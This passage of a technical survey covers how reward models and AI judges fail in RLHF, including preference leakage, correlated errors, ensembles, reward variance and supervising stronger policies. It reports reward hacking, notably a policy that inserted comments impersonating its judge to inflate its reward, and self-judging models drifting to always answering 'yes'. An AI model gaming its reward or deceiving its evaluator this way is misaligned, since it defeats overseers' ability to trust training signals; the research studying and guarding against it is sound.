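The preference leakage score compares the win rate a teacher gives its own student with the average of the win rates both teachers give that student. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher's student 40%, each student's average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

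With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is common but not universal. The next table shows how the score for the first pair changed when the judge was only a relative of the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
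|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Direct descent therefore matters much more than a shared brand name. A developer who fine-tunes a policy on one model's answers should count that model as a close relative of the policy, even if another company made it.

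The score also depends on how the student learns, and it fell to 5.2% when the teachers only compared pairs of answers for DPO. This is encouraging for reward models, since it suggests that a policy picks up less of a judge's style from its verdicts than from its answers. But the experiment used a single round of DPO, and a long reinforcement learning run gives the policy many more chances to learn what the judge favours.

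A judge doesn't seem to need to recognize its own student's answers to show this bias. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out those answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did contain identifiable traces, since a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, which cut the bias score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A related measure of bias compares the judge's errors with human labels. Changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce this measure, but adjusting the judge's scores on a held-out set cut it from 17.8 to 7.3.

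### Similar mistakes across families

Choosing a judge from another family helps only if that family makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity measure extends error consistency by using the models' probabilities and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

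Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple choice. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. Using a larger judge therefore seems to reduce this bias but not remove it. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in quality, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether a free-text answer is right.

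Similarity also appears to limit what a supervisor can teach. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from smaller models, the larger models gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

Language models may be making increasingly similar mistakes. A study of 130 models compared only models from different developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar errors. These are correlations on two benchmarks, and the cause is unclear. If the trend continues, a judge from another company will be a less independent check than it appears.

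### Ensembles and pretraining seeds

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. A majority vote of five models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would be right 94% of the time. But the models in real ensembles usually start from one checkpoint, so their errors overlap.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested how much such an ensemble still helps. They followed the gold-evaluator design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained the five reward models on the same data and varied only the random seed, which set the scalar head's initial weights and the data order.

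The rule for combining the members' scores can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose four members give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4, while all five give a good answer 1.3. Averaging the scores ranks the bad answer higher, at 1.6 to 1.3, while taking the lowest score ranks the good answer higher, at 1.3 to 1.

| Rule | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.3 |
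| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.88 | 1.3 |

The mean gives the bad answer a high reward because one member overrates it, but the two cautious rules don't. In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the cautious rules prevented it. Under PPO, those rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so an ensemble has benefits beyond those of larger reward models.

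Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after working with human preference data. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

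Varying the pretraining seeds in an ensemble of reward models made a larger difference than varying the fine-tuning seeds. Reward models with 3 billion parameters chose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the SFT policy's. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation selected. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers.

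Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against one, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the preference data. A summarisation policy doubled the length of its summaries. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so no rule based on disagreement between members could have caught them.

The difference between the two studies may come from how they defined quality. Coste's gold evaluator both supplied the labels and measured the result, so if it scored lists higher, more lists counted as an improvement. In human data, a slight preference for lists or length can become an error that every reward model learns and the policy then exaggerates.

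Combining scores also requires a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Without one, the lowest or median score is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair near zero.

Much of the later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that attach several linear heads or low-rank adapters to one shared network, and cites a comparison in which the adapters resisted exploitation better. Another approach averages the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. But these methods typically start from one pretrained network, so all members inherit its errors and value biases. Few developers can afford to pretrain five networks. Using reward models from several public families is more practical,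 though the trend towards similar errors suggests that it will work less well than using five independent models.

### When the policy judges itself

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early step towards self-supervision. A language model criticised and revised its own answers using a written list of principles, and the policy learned to imitate the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of answers under similar principles. Those comparisons and human labels for helpfulness trained a separate preference model that supplied the reward. Because this preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, updates to the policy couldn't make the scoring more lenient. The policy could still exploit the preference model's errors, and with too much training its answers became overly harsh or included stock phrases of reassurance.

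*Self-Rewarding Language Models* used the same model as policy and judge. In each round, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The updated model then judged the answers in the next round. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from about 10% to 20%, but its answers also more than doubled in length. The win rate was not corrected for length, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

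In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model used rubrics to compare its own answers to open-ended prompts, and these comparisons supplied the reward. During training, results from tasks with checkable answers also updated the model's judging. These results provide evidence from outside the model, but they can't correct every kind of error. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions, and correct answers to maths problems do little to reveal that bias.

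*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the loop has no outside check on the judge. The policy was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which the policy answered about its own outputs. The reward depended on the share answered "yes". After 400 steps, the policy's score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as length limits.

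The cause is that the same weights write the answers and judge them. An update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making "yes" more likely for any answer, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Dash and colleagues call the result always-yes collapse, and they used four measures to prevent it:

- **Repeated votes.** The policy judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random errors in the reward.
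- **Labelled examples.** The policy also trains as a judge on answers with known labels, so its standard for "yes" doesn't depend only on its own verdicts.
- **Recent answers.** Judge training includes the policy's latest outputs, with labels from the votes. An item counts as met if at least 75% of votes are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Items in between are left out of the judge's training data.
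- **A penalty on leniency.** The objective subtracts a penalty for "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

The table compares these runs with runs that used a separate judge. The self-judging runs with safeguards include the penalty on leniency.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| Policy itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
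| Policy itself, labelled examples, 3 votes | 100 | 75.6 |
| Policy itself, labelled and recent answers, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3 |
| Policy itself, labelled and recent answers, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0 |
| Fixed copy of the initial policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of about 3 points. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the differences between the three safeguarded runs may be noise. The stabilised loop ran for only 100 steps, while the collapse appeared over 400, so it is unclear how long the safeguards would keep working.

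In the run with the fixed copy, the judge couldn't become more lenient, yet the policy didn't improve, so preventing drift isn't enough. The judge also has to distinguish good answers from bad ones better than the initial policy could. In the self-judging runs, the labelled examples probably supplied some of that ability. The loop also depended on checklists from DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing those checklists with ones from the initial policy lowered the result from 82.4 to 75.1.

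Dash and colleagues also compared learning from a judge with imitating a stronger model. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards from GPT-OSS-20B, the policy scored 84.20 on IFEval, compared with 81.93 for a policy trained to imitate answers from GPT-OSS-120B. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on MATH500 from 87.6% to 89.6%, while imitation lowered it to 83.6%.

The 20-billion-parameter judge was a separate model with nearly three times as many parameters as the policy, so this result isn't evidence for self-judging. The comparison changes both the training method and the size of the supervisor, but it does suggest that a smaller model's judgments can be more useful for training than a larger model's example answers when each requirement is easy to check.

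A developer who wants to use the policy as its own judge therefore needs reliable labels from another source. Some labelled failures should be kept out of training so that the developer can regularly test the current judge on the same examples. If the judge accepts a growing share of them, it is becoming more lenient, and the developer should stop the run even if the reward is still rising. The developer should also add new failures to the test set as the policy changes. The set can't reveal mistakes that its human or model labellers also make.

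## Testing a reward model before training against it

The quickest test of a reward model is to give it answers that someone has already ranked and measure how often it agrees with the ranking. Most benchmarks report little besides this share, called accuracy. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused requests from real users. Outside its Ties section, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model earns a point if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing would earn 25%. The test takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

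Accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders the answers, not on the gaps between their scores. It also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. The ranked answers usually come from models other than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

Two reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy but opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. POLAR's developers saw a milder case,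 in which two reward models tied on accuracy but one trained a better policy.

Lai and colleagues suspect that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points. To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference and check the reward models' reasoning against it. On one benchmark, the reasoning behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was slightly smaller on the second benchmark and wider on the third. However, Qwen3-14B also came from the policy's own family, so unsound reasoning may not fully explain why it was the better reward model.

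### Reward variance

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor choice for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the current policy gives to a prompt:

reward variance = average of ( r(x, y) − average score for x )² over the policy's answers y

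Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models both rank them correctly.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.17 |

The simplest policy to analyse, called a tabular policy, has one adjustable number for each possible answer. Without a KL penalty, a training step changes that number in proportion to

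probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

For the best answer, this is 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.003 under model A and 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.17 under model B. The first step towards the best answer is therefore 50 times larger with model B.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models. The time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

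(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 2,500, so if everything else is equal, the minimum times differ by a factor of about 14, the cube root of 2,500. The actual difference can be larger, because the bound is only a lower bound.

The proof assumes that training takes infinitely small steps and uses exact gradients, which would require averaging over every possible answer. Its constants also depend on the network, the answer length and the KL penalty. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to predict how many steps a run will take. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that progress will be fast when variance is high, only that it will be slow when variance is very low.

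Subtracting 0.50 from model A's scores and multiplying by 50 gives model B's scores, which would solve the problem if training used a single prompt and exact gradients. But a real reward model may separate answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, and one multiplier can't suit both. Real training also estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so multiplying the scores multiplies the noise. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends.

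With a KL penalty, small reward gaps also limit how far the policy can improve. At a β of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the best answer over the worst by e^0.2, or 1.2, under model A, and by e^10, or about 22,000, under model B.

### An accurate reward model that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. They made a copy of ArmoRM that ranked answers identically but shrank the scores to a thousandth of their size on half of the training prompts. They compared this copy with five ordinary reward models, each trained on a different mix of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, all labelled by ArmoRM.

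They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts, to put all the models on a common scale. On this scale, reward variance is roughly the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
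|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate copy of the gold evaluator raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, an ordinary reward model also did better than the unaltered gold evaluator, whose variance was only 0.256. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the gains from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

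After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51, but this is partly by construction, since one of the six reward models combined perfect accuracy with very low variance. In four further sets of runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41, so variance is worth measuring but is a weak guide by itself. Averaging it with accuracy predicted the gain better in every set, though in one the correlation was still only 0.29.

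The table also suggests that including pairs written by the policy can remedy low variance. Raising their share from zero to 75% nearly doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7 points, but lowered accuracy on other models' answers by 3 points. A standard benchmark would have ranked the reward model with no such pairs higher. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models, which are accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's, were ineffective for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.

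### Different policies need different reward models

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first model's high-scoring answer but almost never writes the second's can learn quickly from the first model, but gets nearly the same score from the second every time. For another policy, the reverse could be true. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no single reward model is best for every starting policy, although the proof covers only tabular policies.

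They also trained three small policies with four public reward models, using RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The last three columns give the gain in true quality, as measured by the gold evaluator.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B, SFT | Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
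| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model was different for each policy, although the top two for Pythia-1B were within the margin of error. RM-Tulu-V2-8B came third on RewardBench but was the most accurate of the four on UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the training prompts. A test on the developer's own prompts would have been a better guide to its value than the general benchmark was.

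RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and their true quality improved much less than its scores did. High variance is useful only if the reward model also ranks the answers well.

### What changes under GRPO

RLOO preserves the size of the gaps between scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so it removes differences in scale. In the three-answer example, the scores from models A and B both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the policy learns equally fast from either.

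GRPO also magnifies meaningless gaps between rewards. If three equally good answers score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the last still gets an advantage of 1.22, and the policy learns to favour whatever caused the tiny difference. Low reward variance may therefore slow training less under GRPO but add more noise. This makes the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers more important, especially when those answers are close in quality.

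Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public reward models with GRPO, using two answers per prompt. In this setting, standard GRPO turns any gap between the two scores into the same pair of values, so only their order matters. GRM-Gemma-2-2B clearly did best for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.131 against 0.101 for the next best, even though it had the lowest reward variance of the four. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was narrowly ahead for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the Llama SFT policy, the differences were within the margin of error.

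Under GRPO, the best reward model therefore still seems to depend on the policy. But the team didn't repeat the experiment with shrunken scores, so they didn't directly test how much low variance slows GRPO down.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported the mismatch between accuracy and training results, but without a clear explanation. The researchers trained T5 policies of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models, built on a small encoder called Longformer, scored answers for relevance, factuality or completeness. They saved checkpoints throughout reward model training to get a range of accuracies for each quality, such as 49% to 69% for relevance. They then trained policies with PPO against different checkpoints and scored the results with separate reward models.

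For relevance, completeness and factuality, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward model checkpoints rather than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the most accurate reward models. Higher reward variance is another possible explanation for relevance and completeness, where the checkpoints that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones. It can't explain the factuality result, because there the checkpoint that produced the best policy gave less variable rewards.

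The separate reward models that scored the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, less than a point better than the best ones used in training, so it is hard to tell how much the policies really differed. The experiment also covered only one dataset and one reward model architecture, and the policy, T5, is now a very old model. More recently, Raychev and colleagues found that an intermediate judge checkpoint trained a better policy than a later, more accurate one, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to old models. Developers should keep several checkpoints and compare them in training, rather than aim for moderate accuracy.

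### Mistakes that matter less

Some ranking mistakes have almost no effect on training, and a few may even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group as Razin's paper, analyses which answers gain probability during training. A wrong score does little harm if the policy almost never writes that answer. Scoring a bad answer slightly too high usually doesn't matter either, as long as its score stays below the policy's average.

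Less intuitively, a reward model's mistake can help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.11. By the formula for a tabular policy, the push towards the excellent answer is 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.009, while the push towards the mediocre one is 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.078. The policy therefore moves mostly towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, and only the push towards the excellent answer is positive.

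Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that account for how harmful each wrong ranking is. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy. For now, its main practical lesson is to test the reward model on answers the policy is likely to write.

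### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its success in best-of-n much better than its success in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. A strong correlation makes sense because best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

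The team then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The two result columns below cover different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu checkpoints, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
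| Two from Tulu SFT, with other preference data only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Three weak ones from Tulu SFT | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

Very low benchmark scores were a useful warning. Among the nine reward models in the first row, however, a 19-point difference in score had almost no effect on the policy. The reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did best in best-of-16 but barely improved the policy in PPO, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models whose training prompts differed from the PPO prompts also did worse, but by a smaller margin.

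The experiment didn't mix model families in the usual sense, though its results are often taken as a warning against doing so. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and the team used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer. The mismatch came from different training after the base model. Reward models from a different family can also work well, as when Yin and colleagues trained Qwen policies with Llama-based reward models. A difference in lineage therefore justifies a pilot run but isn't enough to reject a reward model outright.

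Reward models built from the checkpoint that did worst in PPO also scored higher on the benchmark. Among reward models trained on the same preference data, those from the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9, those from Tulu checkpoints about 68.5, and those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 72.8. Chat training also raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, from 68.2 to 73.3. Reward models kept particular strengths of their starting checkpoints too. For example, the one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat both 70-billion-parameter reward models on maths. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage.

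Reward models also tend to favour answers from their own starting checkpoint. On 977 prompts, those built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own lineage slightly higher than the other reward models did. A benchmark with answers from only one or two models could therefore give some reward models an unfair advantage.

### The tests in order

The tests below run from cheapest to most expensive, so a developer can drop weak candidates early.

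1. **Held-out accuracy.** Run a public benchmark and a set of preference pairs kept back from training, and look at the results for each domain separately. Use this test to reject poor reward models, not to choose between good ones. With 500 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% could be off by about 4 points in either direction.
2. **Accuracy on the current policy's answers.** Sample pairs of answers to the actual training prompts, and have people or a strong model from another family label them. Include pairs that are close in quality. For a generative reward model, also read a sample of the reasoning behind its correct verdicts.
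3. **Reward variance.** Sample about ten answers to each of 500 prompts, put the scores of all candidates on a common scale, and average the variance within each prompt. No labels are needed. There is no universal pass mark, so compare candidates with similar accuracy, and check how many prompts have almost no spread, because an average can hide them.
4. **Best-of-n under an independent judge.** Let the reward model choose from 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers, and have a judge from another family compare the choices without seeing the scores. The judge's preference should strengthen as n grows. If it weakens, the reward model is already rewarding errors.
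5. **A short pilot run.** Train the policy briefly against the two best candidates with the settings planned for the full run. Score both policies with the independent judge, correcting for length, and include an earlier checkpoint of the reward model if there is enough compute.

The variance test can also reveal problems with how a grader combines its criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured the variance of rubric scores over each policy's answers. It was 0.10 for a single weighted score, 0.17 for accuracy alone and 0.20 for instruction following. Averaging partly cancels the difference when an answer does well on one criterion and badly on another.

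Best-of-n can't replace the pilot run. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally in best-of-n, but policies trained with two of them quickly got worse under PPO. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, while PPO can move much further and find answers that best-of-n would almost never sample. A bad pilot is a good reason to reject a reward model, but the full run still needs monitoring after a good one, because over-optimisation may begin only after the pilot ends.

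### Warning signs during training

A rising reward doesn't reliably show that training is going well, because reward rose steadily in both of Lai and colleagues' runs, including the one that collapsed. Developers need to sample answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and score them on a measure the policy isn't training on.

| Warning sign | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
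| The reward rises but the independent score stalls or falls | Plot both at every saved checkpoint | Pause, repeat the check on new prompts, and return to the best checkpoint if it holds |
| Answers keep getting longer | Compare average length and length-corrected scores | Add pairs in which the shorter answer is better, or try a stronger reward model |
| Many answers share an opening | Count identical first sentences across different prompts | Read the highest-scoring answers and label new pairs that expose the pattern |
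| Lists, headings or stock phrases spread | Track their frequency against the starting policy | Test whether the score changes when only the formatting does |
| Scores within each group become nearly equal | Track reward variance during the run | Check whether the answers are all good, all alike or too hard for the reward model to separate |
| KL divergence rises suddenly | Compare it with earlier runs | Stop at a limit set in advance, as Chen and colleagues did |

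Some of these changes can be harmless. Answers may get longer because the policy has started to explain its reasoning, and scores may converge because it has learned the task. The independent score helps to tell harmless changes from harmful ones, but only if the judge doesn't share the reward model's biases. For example, the length growth under NVIDIA's smallest reward model showed up as a problem only after a correction for style. A small set of blind human comparisons at a few checkpoints is the best protection against a judge that rewards the same shortcuts.

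## Supervising a policy more capable than its supervisor

Every test in the previous section relies on a person or a model that can tell which answers are better. If the policy is more capable than all of them, nobody can reliably label its best answers. A simple argument suggests that training then has to go wrong:

1. To reward a policy correctly, a supervisor has to tell good outputs from bad ones.
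2. Telling them apart takes roughly the ability to produce the good ones.
3. Once the policy exceeds that ability, training therefore rewards outputs that merely look good.

Suppose a policy can write a correct proof, and also a shorter one with a gap that the supervisor can't find. The supervisor gives both full marks for validity, so if it even slightly prefers short proofs, the policy learns to write the flawed one. By this argument, a supervisor has to be at least as capable as its policy, whatever their sizes.

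### How well the argument holds up

Hou found that training can tolerate some random errors, so a supervisor doesn't have to judge every output correctly. But a supervisor that can't follow a certain kind of reasoning is likely to make systematic errors, misjudging that reasoning the same way each time.

A supervisor can often judge work that it could not produce itself. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They point to the widespread belief among computer scientists that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The assumption fails, they note, if a policy answers only "yes" when asked whether a conjecture is true, because checking that answer means settling the conjecture. Asking for an explanation usually restores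 the advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write.

Language models seem to judge answers better than they produce them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five strong models on programming and logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers as right or wrong. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, though, because a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 60% to 74% of the time.

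The predicted failure does occur in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging each solution without a reference answer. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level, peaked at 72.6% and then got worse while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them.

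The policy surpassed its supervisor by 6 points before it learned to exploit the supervisor's errors. This rules out the strictest form of the argument, that a supervisor can never train a policy past its own level. The policy probably had the ability already, and the rewards were accurate enough to bring it out for a while. But the rewards didn't stay accurate, and without reference answers the developer couldn't have known when to stop training.

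### Keeping the overseer ahead of the agent

Paul Christiano has argued that the overseer should be more capable than the agent it trains, so that the agent can't easily find flaws the overseer would miss. One person can't stay ahead of an improving agent for long, but a person working with several copies of that agent might. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which is based on this idea. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the combined answer becomes a training signal for the agent. The improved agent can then help with harder questions.

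Leike and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models and call it recursive reward modelling. The user trains a first agent with ordinary feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent's outputs during training, the second agent helps evaluate a third's, and so on. Each helper's task, assisting with evaluation, is narrower than the task the next agent is learning.

Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give one reward would take far too long. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so a user can train the helpers with ordinary feedback.

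The scheme requires evaluating work to be easier than producing it at every level. The helpers also have to cover every aspect of quality, because the new agent may arbitrarily change any aspect they overlook. Errors must not build up from one agent to the next either. If each level kept 95% of the reliability of the one before, only about 60% would remain after ten levels. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow or can be dampened. They present the scheme as a research direction, with no experiments on the recursion and no guarantee of success.

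They also describe in logical terms what a helper adds. Without one, the user can handle tasks of the form "find an output x that passes this check":

∃x φ(x)

With one helper, the task can be to find an output x that passes the check whatever objection y the helper raises:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The user never has to think of the objections, only to decide whether each one succeeds.

### Critiques from another model

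In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of help on code by training a model to critique ChatGPT's programs. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead the person reading its critique. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

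According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier work at OpenAI found that larger models write better critiques but also produce outputs that are harder to critique. Critiques stay useful only if the helper improves faster than the policy. Both OpenAI studies measured how well people found flaws, and neither shows what happens when a policy trains for a long time on the resulting judgements.

### Debate before a weaker judge

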